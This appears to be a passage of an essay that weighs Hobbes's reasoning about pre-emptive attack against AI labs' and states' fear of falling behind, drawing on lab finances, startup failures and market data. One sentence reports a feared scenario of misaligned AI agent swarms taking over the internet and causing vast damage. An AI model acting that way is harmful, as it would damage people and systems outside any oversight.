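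Two AI developers who both want to avoid an accident may still have one reason to strike first. Each may think that it is careful and the other is reckless. If it also thinks that a careful winner would end the danger, it will want to win the race or stop the other from finishing. Hobbes would have expected this, since he thought that people "will hardly believe there be many so wise as themselves". The two developers could make an accident more likely because each trusts only itself to prevent one.

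### Whether falling behind is death at one remove

The best defence of the analogy is that people need power relative to others to stay alive. A lab or a state may fear falling behind because the leader could later destroy or subject it, in which case its fear is indirectly a fear of death. This fits Hobbes's explanation of why people desire power after power, and his warning that people who only defend themselves while others grow stronger cannot last long.

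Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to link states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. Scholars had generally explained disputes over relative gains by assuming that states had different preferences. On Powell's account, a state could care about a rival's gains even if it did not value being ahead for its own sake.

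Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, feared falling behind for this kind of reason. Jervis quotes his warning to King Edward VII that if the German fleet became superior to Britain's, "the German Army can conquer this country". Grey added that Germany ran no such risk, because no British victory at sea would bring an army closer to Berlin. He was right that the same lead can threaten one side's survival but not the other's. But the British navy could still threaten Germany's colonies and trade.

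For the reply to work, four things must be true:

1. The lead gives the rival the means to destroy or subject the party that is behind, which is more than the means to outsell or embarrass it.
2. Nothing else gives that party enough protection, whether its own weapons, its allies or a common power.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the rival to use it.
4. The party that is behind has reason to suspect that the rival would use it.

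These conditions are harder to meet for states than for Hobbes's farmers. Jervis writes that international life is less brutal than the state of nature partly because states are "not as vulnerable as men". He recalls that when a friend feared war would ruin England, Adam Smith answered that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A lead large enough to permit complete world domination, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, would overcome that resilience, but an ordinary lead might not.

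When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they could agree that the Soviet Union might get ahead and still disagree about whether this would threaten their country's survival. As Jervis tells it, opponents of the programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviets got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

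Suppose, for illustration, that a government sees a 50% chance that a rival's lead would be deadly, a 50% chance that such a lead would last long enough to be used, and a 50% chance that the rival would then use it. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance of destruction if the government falls behind. If it sees a 60% chance of falling behind unless it strikes first, its overall risk from waiting is 7.5%, which is above the 6% at which the farmer in the earlier example should attack. If it sees a 40% chance of falling behind, the risk is 5%, and it should wait. A fear of death that depends on first falling behind can justify a first strike, but a small change in any of these guesses can reverse the conclusion.

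The reply also has to explain why the parties would want peace. A party that races only to survive would accept second place if someone could guarantee its existence and independence, but one that wants the profits or glory of being first would not. Without a common power, even a party that cares only about survival may refuse, because it doesn't trust anyone to keep the promise.

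## What a company loses when it fails

A company can lose one part of itself and keep the rest, whereas a person who dies loses everything at once. It is a legal person that can own property and owe money, and it also has shareholders, employees, founders who control it, models it has trained and a mission it claims to serve. Whether falling behind could kill a lab depends partly on which of these it would have to lose to count as dead.

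A lab that falls far behind can fail in three main ways. A richer company can buy it. The lab can run out of money and go bankrupt, and a court then supervises either a plan to keep it running or the sale of its property to pay its debts. Or a rival can hire most of its researchers without buying the company.

| | Takeover | Bankruptcy | Mass hiring by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | Becomes a subsidiary or merges into the buyer | Survives a rescue plan but not a full sale | Survives, perhaps as a shell |
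| Shareholders' money | Becomes cash or shares in the buyer | Mostly or wholly lost, because lenders come first | Shrinks, unless the rival also pays the company |
| Jobs | Many survive | Many go | Move to the rival, except for those it doesn't want |
| Founders' control | Passes to the buyer | Usually passes to the lenders in the end | Survives, but over much less |
| Models | Pass to the buyer | Stay with a rescued firm or go to a bidder | Stay, with few people left to improve them |
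| Mission | Depends on the buyer | Depends on who ends up in charge | Depends on what the researchers do next |

A takeover at a high price may be the best result for the shareholders and the worst for the founders. Anthropic has separated these interests unusually clearly. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes ordinary Class A shares with one vote each. A company owned by the founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on the profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Shareholders can therefore lose their entire investment while the founders stay in charge, and a hostile buyer should find it very hard to remove the founders.

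A company can also lose its mission while it prospers. OpenAI rewrote its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The largest cut came in 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one about benefiting all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Critics told McQue (2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*) that public ownership would test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. If they are right, commercial success could threaten the company's mission as much as failure would.

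### Whether a company has a right to survive

Hobbes would call a company an artificial person. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, a natural person speaks and acts for himself, while an artificial person speaks and acts for someone or something else. A crowd becomes one person when all its members accept the same representative. Even a bridge can be represented, for example by an overseer, but since it cannot authorize him itself, its owners or governors must do so. Hobbes adds that this requires an existing government.

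The right of nature does not transfer easily to a company. Hobbes derives it from each human being's impulse to avoid death, and a company has no such impulse. Its directors do, but their lives are not in danger. The shareholders cannot give the directors a right to do whatever will save the company, because the shareholders gave up that kind of right when they accepted a government. They kept the right to defend their own bodies, but the company's failure does not physically endanger them.

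In chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, Hobbes says the sovereign limits what a company may do, through its charter and the ordinary law. If its representatives exceed those limits, the members who did not agree are innocent. Directors who sabotaged a rival's data centre to save their own lab could not plead self-defence. Hobbes does compare a company's dissolution to death, calling it "capital" to "such artificial and fictitious bodies", which have no flesh to punish. But in his theory a condemned man keeps a right to resist, and Hobbes gives companies no similar right.

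Hein Jessen (2012), in *The State of the Company*, notes that Hobbes owned shares in the Virginia Company, which ran the English colony in Virginia, and was active in its sister company in Bermuda. Bauer, in *Hobbes, Cavendish, and the Bermuda Company*, adds that he was given serious problems to solve in both companies. In 1624 the Crown dissolved the Virginia Company. The investors lost their money, but the colony carried on under a royal governor.

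States are artificial persons too, and Hobbes allows a sovereign to do what he judges necessary to defend his people. Hein Jessen argues that Hobbes modelled the state on corporations, but that the state, unlike other corporations, is absolute and independent. This difference explains why a state can claim a right that a company cannot. The people in a state depend on it for their lives and have no higher authority to protect them, whereas the people in a company can turn to the state. Hobbes writes in chapter 22 that a man with the commonwealth's protection "needeth not the defence of private force".

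Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how far the labs live under such an authority. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a risk to national security. Anthropic went to court, largely won in August, lost on appeal in September, and then asked for another hearing. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks. Anthropic may have reason to fear the government, but it can challenge the government's actions in court.

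### Why owners may gamble

In chapter 22, Hobbes makes every member of a company of merchants liable for the whole of its debts to outsiders, who cannot be expected to know the members' private arrangements. This rule would give shareholders a strong reason to be careful. Shareholders in modern companies have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. This lets people invest in a risky business without risking their homes, but it also protects them from part of the cost if the business takes too much risk.

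Suppose a firm owes 90 and can choose between two projects. The safe project returns 100 for certain. The risky one returns 150 or 20 with equal probability. The firm pays its lenders first, and the owners keep the rest.

| | Owners get | Lenders get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Risky project succeeds | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Risky project fails | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Risky project on average | 30 | 55 | 85 |

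The risky project is worth 15 less than the safe one overall, but 20 more to the owners, because the lenders lose 35. Economists call taking such a risk gambling for resurrection. The temptation grows as the firm gets closer to failure. If the debt were less than 50, the owners would do better to choose the safe project, since they would have more of their own money to lose. Under Hobbes's rule they would choose it even with a debt of 90. They would have to cover the missing 70 themselves if the risky project failed, so it would be worth minus 5 to them on average.

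The worse Hobbes's farmer thinks death is, the more he has to lose by a fight that might kill him. These owners can lose no more than their shares are worth, however badly the gamble turns out. Some people take desperate risks when they expect to die anyway, but they suffer the worst outcome themselves, while the owners of a failing firm leave much of the loss to others.

Lenders can restrain owners by refusing to lend, or by lending only if the firm avoids certain risks. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders, because a manager has only one career while shareholders can spread their money over many companies. But a founder who cares above all about being first may be less cautious than either.

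Now suppose that the risky project, if it fails, also does 200 of damage to people outside the firm. The firm has only 20 left, which the victims and lenders have to share. Counting the damage, the project loses an average of 15 for everyone combined. It is still worth an average of 30 to the owners, because they get nothing if it fails, with or without the damage. A court can order the firm to pay the full 200, but the order will not change the owners' choice unless they have to pay it themselves. If they did, they would gain 60 when the project succeeded and lose 200 when it failed, an average loss of 70.

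How much of this applies to a frontier lab depends on its finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and he considers it profitable. Owners with that much to lose have little reason to gamble for resurrection. But he estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it held. These are not debts due today, but if sales fell badly short, Anthropic could end up much closer to the firm in the example.

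Even a healthy company can cause more damage to outsiders than it could pay for with everything it owns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That could be more than all of Anthropic's cash. Insurance may not cover the difference. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

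Amodei wants to keep the existing rules under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that liability alone will not ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up". One reason, as the arithmetic above shows, is that the threat of paying damages works well for accidents a company can afford but poorly for the ones people fear most.

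### Afraid on other people's behalf

So far, a lab's failure looks much less serious than a death, and the lab's owners have less to fear from a disaster than the people it would hurt. But some labs say they must also avoid falling behind because a less careful company would take their place and put everyone in more danger.

Amodei gives the fullest version of this mission argument. In his September essay, he writes that refusing to build AI would give up its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explained how Anthropic was supposed to help. Amodei argues there that many organisations can build powerful AI, and that the danger depends heavily on how they do it. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to copy, and can attract talented people,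 so that rivals have to behave better to win them back. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If it works, the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic.

This fear is for other people, so it has a different limit from the fear of death. Hobbes's farmer cannot be content for someone else to survive in his place, but a lab that fears only for humanity should be content to lose to an equally careful rival. It should also be willing to stop if its own work becomes the greater danger, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. But as long as a lab thinks its rivals are worse, it may see every lost customer or engineer as a loss for humanity and compete as hard as if its own survival were at stake.

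Falling behind by a little should not ruin such a mission. Amodei admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for the lead, especially since he thinks the safety standard Anthropic sets is still far too low. So the argument is a good reason for a lab to avoid becoming irrelevant, but a weaker reason to be first.

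The size of a company's lead matters more if it plans to get ahead and then use the lead for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that this is its plan, and expects its lead to be less than a month. CA23 also grants that Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. These points support the claim that a careful lab does some good by competing, but they don't show that it will be able to slow down once it is in front.

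Critics doubt that any company should judge this for itself. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which the Center for AI Safety organised the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

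Hobbes's account of representation supports the critics. In chapter 16, he argues that someone can act for others only with their authority, and that nobody is bound by an agreement made in his name without it. Humanity never appointed Anthropic or any other lab to take risks on its behalf. A defender can answer that a bystander doesn't need a child's authority to pull her from a river, but the bystander isn't endangering other children and doesn't stand to make a fortune from the rescue.

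The labs' behaviour doesn't make clear how much of their fear is for others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. But Anthropic lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and a company interested only in money would probably have tried to keep that business.

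The dropped commitment to pause is weaker evidence of the company's motives than critics suggest. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the reasoning was that a lab that paused alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. A company that sincerely believed the mission argument could reason this way, and so could one that just wanted to win. The newsletter's objection, that each company that loosens its commitments speeds up the race and so gives the others a reason to loosen theirs, applies to both.

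### The promise to help a rival win

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that would have distinguished the two motives. It said that it feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would usually do so once the other project had a better than even chance of success within two years. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

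A company could keep this promise and still lose almost everything in the table above, including its lead and most of its value to investors. Its mission would survive, because helping others to succeed also fulfills it under the Charter. Someone who feared only for humanity could accept these losses, but someone who wanted OpenAI to win could not.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the promise together with a cap on what its shareholders could earn, and said the cap would keep it from chasing profit without limit and taking catastrophic risks. In the worked example, a cap of 15 on what the owners could receive would make the risky project worth only 7.5 to them, so they would choose the safe one, worth 10. OpenAI gave up its cap when it restructured in 2025.

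It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new statement of principles no longer included it. Sam Altman had written that month that the answer to the lure of such powerful technology was to share it broadly, so that "no one" would "have the ring". However, the old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the clause intact. The omission does not formally withdraw the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

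Even in 2018, the promise left OpenAI to decide for itself whether another project was careful enough and close enough to success, and nobody outside could have made it stop. Investors might have objected, and competition law could have made it difficult for two leading companies to work together. The promise also depends on one project being clearly ahead. When several labs are close together and each considers itself the most careful, each can conclude that the others should assist it.

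## What has happened to AI companies that fell behind

Several smaller AI companies have lost their founders, their independence or most of their value since 2024, though none of the labs leading the race in late 2026 has gone bankrupt. Other companies fell behind but stayed rich, and the difference was mostly whether a company had another business to fund it while it tried to catch up.

### Companies that larger firms emptied or bought

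When a small lab runs short of money, a larger company may hire its founders and best researchers and pay the lab for a licence to its technology. The lab can pass the fee on to its investors, and the larger company avoids some of the delay and scrutiny of a merger. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi and had raised $1.3 billion only nine months earlier. Amazon followed in June with Adept, which built AI agents. Adept said that under its original plan, it would have had to spend much of its time raising money to train models.

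Most of the figures below come from press reports, since the companies rarely published their terms.

| Company | Deal | Staff | Investors | Models and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft paid about $650 million, March 2024 | Most of about 70 went to Microsoft | Got back slightly more than they put in | Stayed with Inflection, which turned to business customers |
| Adept | Amazon paid about $330 million, June 2024 | About two-thirds went to Amazon | Roughly got their money back | Stayed with Adept |
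| Character.AI | Google paid about $2.7 billion, August 2024 | The founders and about 30 of 130 staff went to Google | Sold out at about two and a half times the 2023 valuation | Stayed with Character.AI until its bankruptcy |
| Windsurf | Google paid about $2.4 billion, July 2025; Cognition bought the rest | About 40 went to Google, over 200 to Cognition | Made several times their money | Passed to Cognition |
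| xAI | SpaceX bought it for shares worth about $250 billion, February 2026 | Became part of SpaceX | Received SpaceX shares | Passed to SpaceX |

Ordinary employees sometimes did worse than founders and investors. Windsurf was a coding-tool company rather than a lab, and its product ran largely on other companies' models. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, and Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude models when news of the deal came out. After OpenAI's offer lapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive but left most of the staff behind. Cognition, a rival maker of coding agents, bought the remaining business within days. Three weeks later, it laid off 30 of the Windsurf staff and offered the others money to leave.

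Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, two years after Google hired its founders. McKim (2026) writes in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* that Google took "a unique route" to acquiring the company, since it never bought the business itself. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million.

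Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises what the chief executive told the court. In 2024 Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing power, but its revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month. It cut costs by adapting open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run, instead of training its own. In August 2026 it was still losing $8–9 million a month, and many employees had left because they doubted it would survive.

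Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's brand, app and models in a bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. If the court approves both sales, they will bring in a little over $52 million, about a twentieth of investors' 2023 valuation of $1 billion.

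Falling behind was only part of the reason for Character.ai's collapse. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Several families had sued over teenagers who killed or harmed themselves after using the app. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, found that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the lawsuits. It had stopped trying to build the best models well before it ran out of money.

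xAI, Elon Musk's lab, had much more money and ended up inside another of Musk's companies. About half of its twelve founders had left by the time of the merger or soon after it. SpaceX now earns money from one of xAI's rivals. As Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes, SpaceX's prospectus records a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for the use of two clusters of computers until May 2029. The customer is Anthropic, and the computers are in the Colossus data centres, which xAI built to train its own models.

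A company that falls behind can therefore permanently lose its independence. That makes falling behind an existential danger to the company, but it has rarely been a disaster for the people involved. Suleyman, who ran Inflection, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, and Character.AI's founders went back to building frontier models at Google.

### How Google and Meta survived

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The following February, Google's chatbot made a mistake about astronomy in an advertisement, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. For three years, analysts, a Google engineer and a former chief executive said Google was behind, as Bergen and Purnell (2025) recall in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'*. By November 2025, new models and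 a deal to supply Anthropic with chips had persuaded investors otherwise. A few days later, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI.

Google could withstand being behind for three years because people kept using its search engine and advertisers kept buying ads on it. When Axios asked leading AI executives in private which American rival they feared most, all of them named Google, partly because of its "lucrative income streams" (*Google, the sleeping AI giant, awakens*, 2025).

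Meta has survived without catching up. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and it held back the largest one. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's founder in charge of a new laboratory, and reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. Its models still trail those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its advertising business pays for another attempt. The company planned to spend up to $135 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026.

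Google and Meta had years to recover, but we can't learn much from either case about a company that has only its models to sell. Inflection, by contrast, gave up its original plan nine months after raising more than a billion dollars.

### How often the lead has changed

For a long time OpenAI seemed unbeatable. Then opinion shifted to Google in late 2025 and to Anthropic in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October 2026. In November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and an OpenAI model second.

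| Date | In front | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2025 | OpenAI | General opinion |
| Late 2025 | Google | General opinion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | General opinion |
| October 2026 | Google | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis |

The lead thus changed at least four times in about a year. The true order may have been different, because general opinion is a rough measure and rankings of public models leave out the stronger models that labs have not released. Even so, executives at all three companies told Axios that the companies were roughly level.

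A lab can also slip without losing much. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models went through a "rough patch" in the third quarter of 2026 and that the company struggled compared with OpenAI. Its revenue still grew 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion, though investors were disappointed because they had expected faster growth.

### The case that a stand-alone lab faces ruin

A lab that depends on its models for income has to buy computing power long before it knows how much it will sell. Amodei described this problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. At the start of the year, Anthropic's revenue was running at $10 billion a year and had been growing about tenfold annually. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of computing power a year to match. If it did and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's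 no force on earth" that could save the company.

His other examples are worse:

| Growth in revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |

Amodei therefore ordered much less than $1 trillion a year, and said things would have to go "pretty badly" for Anthropic to be in financial trouble. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a competitor who bought that much would pull ahead. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. So the fear of bankruptcy gives a lab a reason to race less hard, which the fear of a neighbour's attack does not give Hobbes's farmer. But Amodei also said a lab cannot stop training new models and rely on its existing ones, because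 it would fall behind and lose its customers.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has committed to buy $750 billion of computing power. That is about eleven times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its customers can cut their spending quickly, but it must pay some suppliers a minimum amount whatever the demand. The company warned investors that if it failed to meet certain obligations, it might default on others, have to repay debts early and lose access to the computers it needs.

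Anthropic told the same investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. Mowshowitz goes further, reading the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's main plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus is the best documentary evidence that a leading lab thinks falling behind could ruin it. That evidence should be discounted somewhat, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Some of the commitments are also easier to escape than the total suggests. InterCapital notes that either side can leave the SpaceX contract at 90 days' notice.

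OpenAI took on even larger plans from a weaker position. In November 2025, when it expected to end the year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion, Altman said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. It later told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030, so a lab may be able to revise its plans before they ruin it. OpenAI has also filed a prospectus, but confidentially (PitchBook, 2026).

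A fall in share prices makes it harder to raise more money. In late October 2026 Google had its worst day ever on the stock market, according to NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 5.5%. The investment bank Jefferies had warned in October that the boom would most likely end in massive "capital destruction" in the United States, and Shontell (2026) sought Alphabet's reply in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*. Yet two weeks after the Nasdaq fell, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion. Investors were evidently willing to fund a lab near the front, but this is little evidence of whether they would rescue one that was falling behind.

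The earlier rescues may also be a poor guide to what would happen in a crash. Microsoft, Amazon and Google paid for Inflection, Adept and Character.AI while their own shares were rising. If all AI companies lost value together, a failing lab would need a buyer just when the likely buyers were cutting their spending. A very large lab would be harder to rescue, because a buyer might have to take on hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

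Investors can lose most of their money even if the lab survives. When Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, PitchBook calculated that justifying that valuation would require revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 40–50%. It estimated that with margins below 35%, the company would be worth 70–81% less.

### What executives say about bankruptcy

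Executives at the richest companies talk as if they fear falling behind more than overspending. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but that he thought being too slow was the greater risk. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, argued for investing early because "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Hobbes's moderate man reasons similarly when he attacks his neighbours before they become too strong.

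In a16z's *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, the investor Gavin Baker says that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, "apparently said internally" that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. Baker doesn't claim to have heard this himself, and Page may not have used those words. A summary on Ground News omits the "apparently" and presents the remark as a direct quotation. The remark is weak evidence of what Page thinks, and weaker evidence of company policy, since he stopped running Alphabet in 2019.

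Talk of bankruptcy also carries little risk for these companies. In the same conversation, the speakers estimated that the large technology companies together hold around $500 billion in cash and add about $300 billion a year after investment. That cushion may be shrinking. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) gives 2026 spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta that add up to as much as $520 billion. Still, Zuckerberg was describing a loss that Meta could survive, whereas Amodei was describing one that would destroy Anthropic, to explain his caution.

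Altman has been unusually calm about the possibility of OpenAI failing. In November 2025 he wrote that if the company made mistakes it could not fix, it should fail, and other companies would continue serving customers. This attitude differs from the fear of violent death, because a person with that fear would take little comfort in knowing that his neighbours would farm his land after he died.

### Whether the winner takes the market

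Amodei told Patel that he did not expect a monopoly. He compared AI with cloud computing, where "three, maybe four" large companies share the market because it costs so much to enter. Facebook, by contrast, came to dominate social networking because people want to join the network their friends already use. A language model has less of this advantage, and Amodei pointed out that customers prefer different models for different jobs. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also said that the race will have more than one winner (Lake, 2025, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner*). Amodei joked that his lawyers never want him to say the word "monopoly", and both men have an interest in saying there won't be one, because a company that predicted its own monopoly would invite an investigation.

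What customers buy gives them some support. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 how businesses divided their spending on language models:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| The three together | 69% | 88% |

The leading company's share fell from 50% to 40%, and a different company now led. But the combined share of companies outside the top three fell from 31% to 12%. The market seems to be getting harder to enter, but it doesn't seem to be producing a single winner. These figures cover only business customers, and OpenAI was much further ahead among consumers.

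Falling prices limit what any leader can charge. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and $0.07 two years later. Open-weight models add to this pressure even when few customers use them. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leaders. Menlo put open-weight models' share of business use at only 11%, down from 19% a year before.

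Cheap alternatives protect customers from a monopoly, but they make falling behind more dangerous for a lab. Patel argued that a lab's profits depend on how much better its models are than the next best alternative, so a lab without a frontier model would make no money. Amodei disagreed that labs would have to keep improving forever to stay profitable. But if Patel is even partly right, the market can nearly ruin the company in fifth place even if the leader doesn't take all of it. A stand-alone lab has much more reason to fear dropping out of the leading group than slipping from first to third. Outside that group, it would have to ask investors for hundreds of billions of dollars while selling something customers could get elsewhere for very little.

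## What a state loses when a rival gets ahead

A state that falls behind in technology usually goes on collecting taxes and guarding its borders, as Britain did after the United States overtook it. Unlike a company, a state can't be liquidated by a court or simply bought by a richer state. But some states have disappeared after a stronger rival got ahead. How much a government has to fear depends on how far its state could fall and how often states in its position have fallen that far.

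### A scale of losses

The losses below run from the mildest to the worst.

| Loss | Example | Did the loser recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | The Soviet Union beat the United States to the first satellite in 1957 | Yes, with the moon landing 12 years later |
| Market share | Japan's share of world semiconductor sales fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth in 2019 | Not so far |
| Influence | American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt in 1956 | Only partly |
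| Dependence | Treaties with Western powers limited the tariffs that Qing China could charge | Yes, after more than 80 years |
| Loss of an independent foreign policy | Japan took over Korea's foreign relations in 1905 | Yes, after Japan's defeat in 1945 |
| Annexation | The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940 | Yes, in 1991 |
| Destruction of the population | German forces caused the deaths of most of the Herero people, in what is now Namibia, between 1904 and 1908 | The survivors' descendants won independence in 1990, but nothing could bring back the dead |

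An existential loss would permanently end a state's existence or independence. Losing prestige, markets and influence falls far short of that. Dependence on a rival's AI is harder to classify. A country that used it to run its army, hospitals and power grid would still be formally sovereign and vote at the United Nations, but it could refuse the rival very little if the rival could switch the systems off. If the country could never replace those systems, it would in practice have lost its independent foreign policy.

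The losses become existential at that point on the scale if they are permanent, though people at the time often can't tell whether they are. Poland vanished from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918, after everyone who had seen it vanish had died.

A sovereign also has reason to care about the milder losses. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that the people's safety means more than "a bare preservation" and includes the other comforts they can earn by lawful work. A ruler who let his country grow poor while its neighbours grew rich would fail in his duty. This is a good reason to compete, but it is much weaker than a right to do anything necessary to survive.

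Rulers have a more personal reason to fear falling behind, because they can be killed even if their state survives. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Rebels killed him in 2011, after NATO aircraft had attacked his forces for months. Libya kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations. A government that describes a rival's lead as a threat to the nation may mainly mean a threat to its own leaders.

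### Hobbes on the death of commonwealths

In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes the state as an artificial man whose soul is sovereignty, whose sickness is sedition and whose death is civil war. In chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, he argues that people design commonwealths to last as long as mankind, so when one perishes by "intestine disorder" the fault lies with those who built it. The causes he gives include rulers who accept less power than they need and subjects who believe that each of them may judge good and evil for himself, or that several authorities can share the sovereign power.

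Rivalry between states can bring on these diseases. Hobbes says that foreign governments miss few chances to weaken their neighbours, citing French help for the barons who rebelled against King John. Envy of a richer rival can do as much damage as interference, so a state that falls behind can collapse even if nobody invades it. Hobbes had no doubt that many people in England welcomed the troubles of the 1640s because they had seen the Low Countries grow rich and supposed that England only had to change its form of government to do the same.

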